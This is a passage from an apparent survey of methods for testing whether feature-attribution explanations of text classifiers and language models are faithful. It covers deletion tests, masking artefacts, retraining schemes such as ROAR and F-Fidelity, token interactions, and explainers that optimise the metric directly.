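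*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) makes this objection to a later version of soft removal that Zhao and Shan developed for generative models. That version zeroes whole tokens at random, using each token's score as the probability of keeping it in the sufficiency test and of removing it in the comprehensiveness test. An explainer that gives high scores overall therefore keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which can improve both results even if it is no better at identifying the important words. The following figures are for the language model Llama on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own explainer, combines gradients with attention.

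| Explainer | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat three real explainers here, apparently because the random scores left at least four times as many words in the input. The same problem could affect Zhao and Aletras's original version, where the scores also determine how much of the input remains.

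Huang and Chan's repair raises all of an explainer's scores to a common power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. Suppose one explainer gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the repair, the test keeps an average of 0.92 tokens for the first explainer and 1.4 for the second. With a target average of 0.35, the repair raises the first explainer's scores to the power 0.5, which makes them equal to the second's, so both explainers get the same result. The repair cannot change a score of zero, so an explainer that gives zero to 60% of the tokens cannot reach an average above 0.4.

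Huang and Chan varied the target from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the resulting curve for eight explainers and a set of random scores, using two language models and five datasets. On sufficiency, random scores now came last on average for both models, as they should. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight explainers for one model and two for the other. In the example curves, explainers beat random scores only when the target is above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether the explainers put the top tokens in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

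Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but for one of them this depends on its score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores can exceed 1 because removing part of the input can change the output more than blanking all of it. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average for that model falls from 0.919 to 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for plain attention weights.

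### Source code

Removing tokens from code raises further problems, because a program has to follow a strict grammar and its names refer to one another. The following C function returns one of eight prices:

```c
int get_price(unsigned item_index) {
    static int prices[8];
    if (item_index <= 8)
        return prices[item_index];
    return 0;
}
```

The valid positions in `prices` run from 0 to 7, but the check also allows 8, so the function can read past the end of the array. Suppose an explainer gives its highest score to the last `item_index`, the one in square brackets.

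The top-ranked token may be only part of a name, because many models split long names into pieces, such as `item_index` into `item`, `_` and `index`. Removing only `index` from `prices[item_index]` leaves `prices[item_]`, which refers to a variable that does not exist. The researcher can instead add up the scores of the pieces and remove the full name, but a sum favours long names, and k then counts names instead of tokens.

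Deleting the full name leaves `prices[]`, which is not a valid expression in C. A detector that processes code as a sequence can still compute a probability for it, but one that uses a graph must first parse the code, and the parser may fail or produce a different graph. If the graph changes, any drop in probability reflects the lost connections as well as the lost name.

Replacing the name with `k` in this one place gives `prices[k]`, which is grammatical but refers to an undeclared variable. The function also no longer checks the same variable that it uses to read the array. Renaming all three occurrences of `item_index` to `k` keeps the two the same and preserves the program's behaviour. If the probability falls after the full renaming, the detector relied on the name itself, but if it stays the same, the detector may still rely on what the variable does.

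With preprocessing that uses placeholders, like VulDeePecker's, such renaming doesn't change the network's input, so the drop is zero whatever the detector has learned. The preprocessing can also hide an edit that matters, such as changing the check to `item_index <= 7`, which repairs the function. If both 7 and 8 become INT0, the detector receives the same input before and after the repair.

The result can also depend on whether the researcher deletes tokens before or after preprocessing. Suppose preprocessing renames variables in order of appearance, so that `item_index` becomes VAR0 and `prices` becomes VAR1. If the researcher deleted every `item_index` first, `prices` would become VAR0 instead, so removing one variable would also change the name of another.

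Sampling a replacement from a language model can remove the flaw itself. The model may well replace `<=` with `<`, which repairs the function, and a good detector should then lower its predicted probability of a vulnerability. With MASK in the same place, the probability might fall only because the line no longer makes sense. Cheng and colleagues found that edits unrelated to the vulnerability could sway detectors even after training on a balanced dataset, and concluded that this undermines fidelity scores.

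### Generative models as classifiers

A generative language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, not for each class. Researchers therefore put the text into a prompt that asks for one of several labels, and use the probability of the label word. They must also decide how to treat the probability that goes to words that are not labels.

Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. After the removal, these probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The probability of "positive" has fallen by 0.30, and its lead over "negative" has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20. But "positive" has 0.75 of the two labels' combined probability both before and after. The removal has made the model less likely to answer with either label, without changing which label it favours.

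Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the removal. The distance is zero if nothing changes and grows with any change, including one that makes the original answer more likely. A large distance therefore does not show that the removed tokens supported the answer.

Prompts also contain instructions, answer options and formatting marks, which an explainer may rank above the text being classified. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that LRP and gradient times input often gave their highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. These scores may be faithful, since the network's internal processing depends on the marker, but they don't explain why a review counts as positive. Removing the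 marker could lower the probability simply by breaking the prompt's format.

Lan and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring and removing only the passage's tokens, not the instructions or special tokens. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, try to subtract the template's influence. They run the prompt without any text, record the network's internal representation, and subtract it from each token's representation before ranking the tokens. They then replace the top-ranked tokens with whitespace and measure the fall in accuracy and confidence. Their explainer came last of three in four of their nine accuracy comparisons, although they describe it as consistently first or second. The comparison also lacks a random baseline.

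### Self-explanations and human rationales

Generative models can also produce explanations on request. Brandl and Eberle asked four models to classify a text and then list the words or passages that supported the answer. They compared these self-explanations with human rationales (passages that people had marked) and with the scores from LRP and gradient times input. One task used film reviews averaging 21 tokens. In another, the models checked news articles averaging 945 tokens for signs of forced labour.

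For English film reviews, agreement between the self-explanations and the human rationales was mostly moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the news articles, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of forced labour.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked more and more tokens and measured how far the correct answer's probability exceeded the alternative's. The words in self-explanations and human rationales are not ranked, so the researchers had to choose an order. At each step they masked the tokens that reduced the probability gap most, one at a time for reviews and three at a time for articles. With this order, self-explanations produced the steepest early fall in the gap, ahead of human rationales and LRP.

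This comparison favours the self-explanations, because the test itself helped to order their tokens, while LRP ranked its tokens without that help. When Brandl and Eberle masked the words from the self-explanations in random order, the effect was weaker. The models may have selected relevant words, but the steep fall also depended on the search for the best order.

The explanations also selected different kinds of tokens. For the news articles, common function words such as "the" and "of" made up 34% to 39% of the top 5% of tokens from human rationales, because people tend to mark whole phrases. For LRP the share was 12% to 25%, and its selections included publishers' names, dates and parts of web addresses. The masking curves cannot show whether the models used these tokens as shortcuts or whether the tokens merely affected the models' internal processing.

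On the long articles, the correct answer's lead first fell and then partly recovered as more tokens were masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that the articles contain conflicting evidence, so removing one phrase changes the meaning of another. The order of removal offers a simpler explanation. If the tokens that cause the largest fall are masked first, those that count against the answer are masked later, which raises its probability again. The random order produced no pronounced dip, which fits this explanation.

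Such a recovery makes the score depend heavily on where the test stops. Suppose the lead starts at 0.80, falls to 0.20 after 5% of the tokens are removed, and rises to 0.60 after 40% are removed. The drop is 0.60 if the test stops at 5% but 0.20 if it stops at 40%.

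## When the drop measures how strange the edited input is

When a probability recovers as more words are deleted, the classifier may be responding to the odd text as well as to the missing words. This raises a general objection to deletion tests, which use the drop in probability to measure the evidence that the removed tokens supplied. The edited inputs are unlike the classifier's training data, and its output on such out-of-distribution inputs depends partly on arbitrary details of training. The drop therefore combines the lost evidence with the effect of the unfamiliar input, and the score does not separate them.

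Nobody disputes that people interpret the score as a measure of lost evidence, but only experiments can show that the edited inputs are unfamiliar to the classifier, that its output on them is partly accidental, and that the accidental part is large enough to matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this argument using photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a fixed average colour, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs edited this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form. However, replacing 90% of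 a photograph is an extreme edit, and results for text may differ.

Hase and colleagues share the concern but think it needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for one particular trained model, the probability clearly fell because the researcher changed the tokens. A model that coped well with damaged inputs would be a different model. They argue instead that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, so a score that also reflects the random starting point of training is "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

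They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with MASK turns every input into the same unfamiliar symbol. Suppose the classifier gives "great" a probability of 0.97 for "positive" and gives MASK 0.90. Masking "great" then produces a drop of 0.07. A second training run might produce a classifier that scores every real word the same but gives MASK only 0.20. The drop would then be 0.77, and the difference of 0.70 would come entirely from the score for MASK.

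### Evidence from text

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested a sentiment classifier on an excerpt from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked the words with integrated gradients and removed them in that order, once by replacing them with UNK and once by deleting them. The table shows the probability of "positive" after each removal.

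| Word removed | With UNK | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| "beautiful" | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| "images" | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| "solemn" | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| "The" | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| "and" | 0.948 | 0.946 |

Masking the three content words lowers the probability from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%, even though "words" is now the only word left. "The" is unlikely to have been evidence against a positive review. A classifier with almost no evidence should also return a probability close to the share of positive reviews in its training data, which was far below 95% for this collection.

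When the top-ranked tokens are replaced with UNK, this text's deletion fidelity is 0.274 at k = 3 but 0.043 at k = 5. When they are deleted, the values are 0.111 and 0.045. AOPC over the five removals is about 0.08 with UNK and 0.04 with deletion, so changing only the removal operation roughly doubles the score. One excerpt shows only that this can happen, but a related problem was common. Crothers and colleagues found that in about 35% of the sampled reviews from this collection, the classifier's decision never changed, no matter how many words they masked.

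They also measured how far masking moves a text from the original data. They represented each text by the average of its token vectors in the network's second-to-last layer, then measured the cosine distance of the masked texts from the centre of the unmasked ones. This distance grew in every dataset for both networks they tested. For tweets about climate change, masking half the average text length shifted the centre by 0.46 for BERT. The vectors also became more uniform as the same symbol filled more of each text.

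In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, masking two tokens moved short texts farther than long ones. Film reviews averaging 12 tokens ended up far from the original reviews, while Wikipedia comments averaging 97 tokens barely moved. But the researchers had to mask an average of 69.6% of the tokens in those comments before BERT changed its decision.

These measurements support the claim that masked texts are unfamiliar, but some of the movement is expected because removing a word like "beautiful" changes a review's meaning, which should move its vector. Crothers and colleagues did not compare the masked texts with natural rewrites that lost the same content. A large distance also does not establish that the output is wrong, and they only infer that unfamiliarity may cause the changes in prediction.

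Masking every token gives a cleaner test, because only the text's length remains and the most common class is about the best possible guess. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary training did worse than this guess on fully masked texts. Lost evidence cannot explain accuracy below that level, so part of the output must come from how these classifiers happen to respond to masks.

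In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier made confident predictions for garbled medical text. They had trained it on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay would be longer than the median. They wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and used LIME to mask random tokens in 500 copies. The classifier gave 86 of the copies (17.2%) a probability of a long stay above 0.75. One of these, with a probability of 0.778, began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease."

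This evidence is weaker than it looks. The garbled note still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, which may be legitimate reasons to predict a long stay. The intact note also differs from the training data, because it concerns a heart problem and the classifier learned from kidney-stone patients. Miok and colleagues do not report the probability for the intact note, so readers cannot tell how much masking changed it.

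In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word while the model kept its prediction, until the remaining words made no sense to human readers. The model stayed confident on these fragments, so they would get excellent sufficiency scores even though no person would accept them as a reason for the prediction.

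### Why rankings may survive

Most deletion tests compare several explainers on one model and use the same MASK symbol for all of them. If unfamiliarity adds the same amount to every drop, the ranking stays the same. In the single-word example, changing the output for MASK from 0.90 to 0.20 adds 0.70 to the drop for every positive word and does not change their order. Crothers and colleagues themselves accept the test for comparing explanations of the same model.

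The clinical study gives some support to this reply. Miok and colleagues removed LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens one at a time from 20 real summaries. Confidence fell sharply after the first one or two removals, but declined more gently when they removed random tokens. Both kinds of removal damaged the summaries, so damage alone does not explain the difference.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested the reply more directly. They created six versions of an explainer's scores, ordered by quality, by mixing in increasing amounts of random noise. They then checked whether a deletion test recovered that order. The ordinary test did so almost perfectly for recurrent networks that classified film reviews and answered yes-or-no questions.

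On photographs, the ordinary test could fail badly. For one explainer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, it tended to rank the noisier explanations higher. Its correlation with the expected order was −0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 an exact reversal. The success on text is encouraging, but the task was easy because an explainer and its noisy copies differ in random ways, whereas two real explainers may systematically prefer different kinds of token.

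That difference matters because some removals damage a text more than others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured this damage for Gemma, a generative language model. It counted an edited film review as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, 19.9% of the edited reviews were out-of-distribution when a gradient-based explainer chose the tokens to delete, compared with 81.4% when Kernel SHAP chose them. The model, removal operation and amounts removed were the same in both cases.

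Damage to the input from deleting tokens can determine which explainer ranks higher. Suppose explainer P selects tokens that contribute 0.20 to the probability, and the sentence still reads naturally without them. Explainer Q's tokens contribute only 0.05, but deleting them breaks the grammar and lowers the probability by another 0.25. Q then ranks above P, with a total drop of 0.30 against 0.20.

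Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that rankings of explainers for the instruction-trained Gemma differed greatly depending on whether tokens were deleted, replaced with UNK or MASK, or hidden from attention. For a version trained to classify the reviews, the rankings largely agreed, and almost no edited text counted as out-of-distribution. They attribute this to training on the task, which makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. The same training may also make the model bad at detecting unusual wording, so the low count is weaker evidence than the agreement between rankings. The reply has reasonable support for classifiers trained on their task, but it does not extend to general-purpose models that researchers prompt for a label.

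### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an explanation for every training and test image, replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the explainer found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels replaced. The altered test images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on images with the same kind of damage.

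Three common basic explainers, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random selection. Two methods that combine explanations of many slightly noisy copies of the input did far better. The experiment took more than a thousand training runs, with five for each combination of 18 explainers, five levels of removal and three image collections.

ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs very likely informed the original network too. When accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a sentiment classifier relies only on an opening comma, and a faithful explainer ranks that comma first. ROAR removes the comma from every review and trains a new classifier, which learns from the remaining text and is just as accurate, so the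 faithful explanation looks worthless.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues also shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Each input has 16 numbers, and only four carry information about the class. They removed the other twelve first, which they consider the worst possible order. A linear model without retraining quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until all twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues regard this as a success for retraining.

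Their formula permits another conclusion, that the original model relies on all 16 numbers. All 16 contain the same random noise, which is about ten times as large as the useful signal. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative numbers to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The test without retraining correctly detects this reliance. Retraining instead tests a property of the data, namely which inputs carry information about the class.

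*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text and tries to account for duplicate evidence. Its example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explainer ranks "great" first and "movie" second, ROAR masks both, and a new classifier can still use "liked". The paper's version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new classifier, and computes a new explanation for it before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier has to use "liked", so a faithful explainer should rank that word highly.

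They summarise the result as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the explainer's masking. They divide this by the largest possible area, which would occur if accuracy fell immediately to its level on fully masked text. Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, none of the four explainers was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth the extra computation. On long medical records with much repeated information, plain gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version of the test.

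Recursion moves the test even further from the original model, because both the classifier and the explanations are new after the first round. In the comma example, an explainer's score would come mainly from explaining later classifiers that had learned from the prose. The procedure also requires an explanation for every text in every round, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP, and large language models are difficult to retrain.

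Retraining can also let the new classifier learn to predict the label from the positions of the masks. If an explainer tends to select the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the classifier can identify the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy stays high, and the explainer gets a bad score even if it found the right words.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, distorted the result in a different way, by altering finished image explanations with fixed rules that used neither the model nor the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier explanations tended to score better on all three image datasets. These results concern images, but they show that an explanation can get a better ROAR score without being more faithful.

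### Training with masks from the start

Another approach prepares the model for missing tokens during its original training. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the original label. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

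The explainers' scores changed considerably. The table below is for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. It includes Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, training with gaps | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, training with gaps |
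|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.753 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| Anchors | 0.557 | 0.489 | 0.119 | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.329 |

The comprehensiveness ranking is the same in both columns, and LIME also beat the other two methods on this measure in the four other datasets in this comparison. For sufficiency, Anchors is clearly ahead of LIME after ordinary training but behind it after training with gaps. This makes sense because the sufficiency test removes at least half of the text, while the comprehensiveness test removes at most half. So the claim that rankings stay the same is safer when the test removes few tokens.

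Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated many of the original scores, because such inputs can more easily push a model to extreme confidence. Their training may also have changed what the model relies on. A model that often has to classify a text from a tenth of its words during training may learn to use every available clue. Removing any few words would then change its output less, even if unfamiliarity had never affected the scores.

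In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues use a wider range of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in each remaining text. RoBERTa's average accuracy on intact text did not fall across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Training was sometimes unstable on two artificial question-answering tasks.

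They also checked whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the network. They recorded its internal values on masked validation texts, then used a statistical test to see whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual values. They ran the test separately for each explainer, because the masks an explainer selects may differ from random ones. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no difference, though one may still exist.

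The test masks an explainer's top tokens in steps and recomputes the explanation of the partly masked text after each step, without retraining the classifier. On film reviews, the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve was 51.6% for occlusion with signed scores, 31.8% for signed integrated gradients and 12.2% for plain gradients. Gradient times input did worse than random, at −3.7%. Occlusion has an advantage here because it masks tokens as the test does.

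If a developer uses the mask-trained classifier in practice, this test is run on the model that makes the decisions. It cannot assess a classifier that is already in use, because the developer would first have to replace it with a mask-trained one. The method also builds on models like RoBERTa, whose general training already includes masks. Madsen and colleagues leave generative models, whose general training does not include masks, to future work.

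### Testing a fine-tuned copy

F-Fidelity generates explanations from the original model but scores them on a copy. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. F-Fidelity uses the same copy for every explainer, so it takes much less compute than ROAR. The positions of the random masks also don't leak the class, since no explainer chose them.

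The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked set, but never a larger share of the text than was removed in training. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, training removed up to 10 of them, and the test normally removes half of the top-ranked set. For a set of 10 tokens, it removes a random 5. For a set of 40, half would be 20, which is over the limit, so it removes a random 10. It repeats the random draw several times and averages the fall in accuracy.

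In the experiment with noisy explanations of CIFAR-100 images, F-Fidelity had a correlation of 0.60 with the expected order, compared with −0.81 for the ordinary test and −0.99 for ROAR. It had no advantage on text, because the ordinary test was already almost perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler test for models that stay accurate when parts of the input are missing, as many text classifiers do. They suggest first checking whether a model does so by removing different fractions of the input and measuring its accuracy.

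They also use the method to estimate how many tokens matter. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score rises until the top-ranked set contains all the most influential tokens and falls once the set becomes much larger. The proof assumes Shapley-based explanations and inputs that fall into tiers of equal importance, but real text may not fall into such tiers.

The drawback is that the explanation describes the original network, but the score depends on the copy. If the further training lets the copy predict correctly without a word that the original needed, a correct explanation gets a lower score. The copy is likely to be closer to the original than a ROAR network trained from scratch, because it starts from the original's parameters, but this assumption needs checking. Removing only a small random part also makes it harder to see what happens when all the important tokens are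 removed together.

### Writing natural replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave the tested model unchanged and use a second language model, the editor, to write replacements. They train the editor to restore texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, given each text's label. At test time, they mask the top 10% of tokens in a text and give the editor the tested model's second-choice label. If the rewritten text does not change the prediction, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. The explainer that changes the prediction with the smallest share of tokens masked counts as the most faithful.

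If "beautiful" is masked in the positive review "a beautiful film", the editor might write "a dull film". With the instruction-trained Gemma and the tokens chosen by Kernel SHAP, the two smaller editors produced out-of-distribution reviews in about 2% of cases, and the largest editor in 6.4%. Replacing the same tokens with UNK produced them in 99.8% of cases. The three editors gave similar rankings of the explainers.

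With the smallest editor and the version of Gemma trained on film reviews, a gradient-based explainer had to mask 33.5% of the tokens on average to change the prediction, compared with 44.6% for random selection and 45.7% for integrated gradients. These averages count a text as 50% if its prediction never changed. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps between the baseline and the input, compared with 50 in the Recursive ROAR study. For news articles and the instruction-trained model, no explainer consistently beat random selection.

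This method does test the original model, but the editor adds evidence for another class, whereas a deletion test measures what happens when a token's contribution disappears. Suppose the explainer selects "new" in "a new film that I loved". The editor could write "a dreadful film that I loved" and change the prediction, although "new" contributed nothing. The explainer would then get credit for finding a convenient place to insert a negative word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model, and that generating long texts takes a lot of computation.

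### Faithfulness relative to an edit

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effects of edits that the model's training covered. Whether an explanation qualifies depends on which edits are permitted and the tolerance for error. If the scores imply that masking a word will lower the logit by 2.0 and it actually falls by 1.7, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

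The definition settles some of the ambiguity by requiring a researcher to state whether a claim of faithfulness concerns masking or deletion, since an explanation can be faithful for masking and not for deletion. The Guide Labs researchers who proposed it apply it to Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked tokens at every level of masking from none to all. Inputs with masked tokens therefore resemble the model's training data.

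Deletion fidelity checks only whether the top-ranked tokens have a large combined effect, while the new definition requires the scores to predict the size of each effect. An explainer that ranked every token correctly but scored every effect at twice its true size would do well on deletion fidelity and could fail the new definition.

The training requirement also excludes most existing classifiers, however good the explainer is. An explanation might correctly identify the words that determined an ordinary sentiment classifier's decision and still not count as faithful under masking, because the classifier was never trained on masked reviews.

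## Tokens that act together, and explainers built to win the test

Suppose a classifier handles incomplete texts perfectly, so that every drop in probability reflects lost evidence. A correct explanation can still score badly, because the effect of removing one token often depends on which others remain. The score also rewards an explainer for finding the tokens whose deletion lowers the probability most, which may not be the tokens the classifier relied on.

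### When either of two words is enough

A hypothetical classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and 0.2 if it contains neither. No other token has any effect. In the review "A superb film with excellent acting", removing either word alone leaves the probability at 0.9, but removing both lowers it by 0.7.

Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the second adds nothing. Each word therefore gets (0.7 + 0) / 2, or 0.35, and every other token gets zero. These scores identify the right words, yet their deletion fidelity at k = 1 is zero, the same as for an explainer that ranks "film" first. At k = 2, deletion fidelity depends on whether the explainer ranks both words in its top two.

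| Top-2 set | Drop when removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb", "excellent" | 0.7 | 0 |
| "superb", "film" | 0 | 0 |
| "film", "with" | 0 | 0.7 |

Deletion fidelity gives a half-right set of tokens the same score as a wholly wrong one. Sufficiency distinguishes the half-right set from the wrong one but not from the correct one, so a researcher needs both measures to tell all three apart.

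Redundant words may explain some weak results on real data. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) trained BERT to recognise counter speech (replies that oppose hateful messages). They removed the four highest-ranked tokens in turn from 535 YouTube comments and 55 Twitter replies. The median change in probability was close to zero with LIME, integrated gradients and an attention-based explainer. They suggest that deleting one of several swearwords changes little because the others preserve the meaning, and that deleting a token may leave other parts of the same word, which may still have influenced the classifier.

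They did not test either idea, for instance by deleting all the swearwords in a comment at once. Redundancy also doesn't easily explain why removing some top-ranked tokens raised the probability, as happened with integrated gradients and the attention-based explainer. But redundancy does make a small drop weak evidence against an explainer.

### When two words matter only together

Now suppose that a classifier gives "The film is not bad." a probability of 0.9 for "positive" only because both "not" and "bad" are present. Removing either word lowers the probability by 0.7, to 0.2, and removing the other as well changes nothing. The Shapley values are again 0.35 each, because whichever word is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.7.

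The important words therefore have the same Shapley values in both classifiers, but deletion fidelity at k = 1 is 0 for "superb" and 0.7 for "not". At k = 2, the set "not" and "film" scores 0.7, as high as the correct pair, even though only one of its two words is correct.

A real classifier would probably treat "bad" on its own as evidence against a positive review. Suppose the probability of a positive review is 0.9 with both words, 0.1 with "bad" alone, and 0.5 with "not" alone or with neither. Removing "not" then lowers the probability by 0.8, but removing both words lowers it by only 0.4. At k = 2, an explainer that selects "not" and "film" scores twice as high as one that selects "not bad", the phrase the classifier used.

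Whether Shapley values are the right standard is open to dispute. Sarpong and Commey argue that every explainer makes assumptions, and that choosing one means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. Occlusion measures the effect of removing each token alone, so it gives "superb" and "excellent" zero each, and gives "not" and "bad" 0.7 each in the simpler version of the example. These scores are accurate, but they measure something different from Shapley values. The problem with half-right sets remains under either standard, because the classifier ignores "film" by construction.

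The infidelity measure, which Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison, tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It adds up the scores of the removed tokens to predict the drop, squares the error, and averages over a chosen collection of edits. For "superb" and "excellent", Shapley values predict a drop of 0.35 when either word is removed alone, although the real drop is zero. They correctly predict a drop of 0.7 when both are removed. If the three edits count equally, the infidelity is 0.082. Scores of 0.233 each would reduce it to 0.054, so they do better than the Shapley values on this measure. No scores can reduce it to zero, because each would have to be zero while their sum was 0.7, so one number per token cannot describe this classifier completely.

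### Choosing k and removing tokens as a set

If any one of several words is enough to support the prediction, the score stays at zero until k is large enough to remove them all. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful," where k may have to be at least 3. Researchers rarely know this number in advance, which is a good reason to report several values of k.

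Averaging over those values recovers some of the lost information. For k = 1, 2 and 3, a ranking that starts with "superb" and "excellent" has drops of 0, 0.7 and 0.7, an average of 0.467. The ranking "superb", "film", "excellent" averages 0.233, and a ranking with neither word in its top three averages zero. But correct rankings can still have different averages, since the one for "not bad", in the simpler version, averages 0.7. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that joint effects also make the best attainable score differ between models.

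Removing tokens one by one, restoring each before the next, gives different results from removing them together. The drops in probability from single removals add up to 0 for "superb" and "excellent" and to 1.4 for "not" and "bad", although removing either pair together lowers the probability by 0.7. A joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops suggests that the tokens can replace each other, and a smaller one suggests that they depend on each other. Checking every set soon takes a lot of computation, because a 20-token text has 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five.

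Some explainers score pairs directly. Sun uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The comparison starts from the top three span pairs and adjusts the number of tokens for the other types, so that no type scores better just by removing more text. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses the same two measures for an explainer designed to account for interactions. A good comprehensiveness score shows that the chosen tokens matter as a group, but not how they interact. For example, removing "superb" and "excellent" produces the same drop as removing "not" and "bad".

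### Searching for the best score

Anyone who can run the classifier can calculate the deletion score of any ranking, so an explainer can search for the ranking with the best score without using any theory of what makes a token important. Hase and colleagues searched for explanations this way, optimising sufficiency or comprehensiveness directly. Zhou and Shah call such metrics "solvable" and ask why anyone who trusts them would use another explainer.

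A 19-word sentence has more than 10^17 possible rankings, so Zhou and Shah use beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates:

1. Try each word as the most important one, and calculate the score for that step.
2. Keep the B best candidates, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each candidate with every word it does not yet contain, add the score for the new step, and again keep the B best.
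4. Repeat until the ranking contains every word.

This works because the metrics depend only on the order of the words and add up contributions from each step, so a partial ranking has a partial score. Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over every number of words from none to all. Including sufficiency helps with redundant words. In the "superb" example, deleting any one word leaves the probability unchanged, but keeping only "superb" gives a probability of 0.9.

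They tested the search, with a beam size of 100, on a RoBERTa classifier for sentences from film reviews.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
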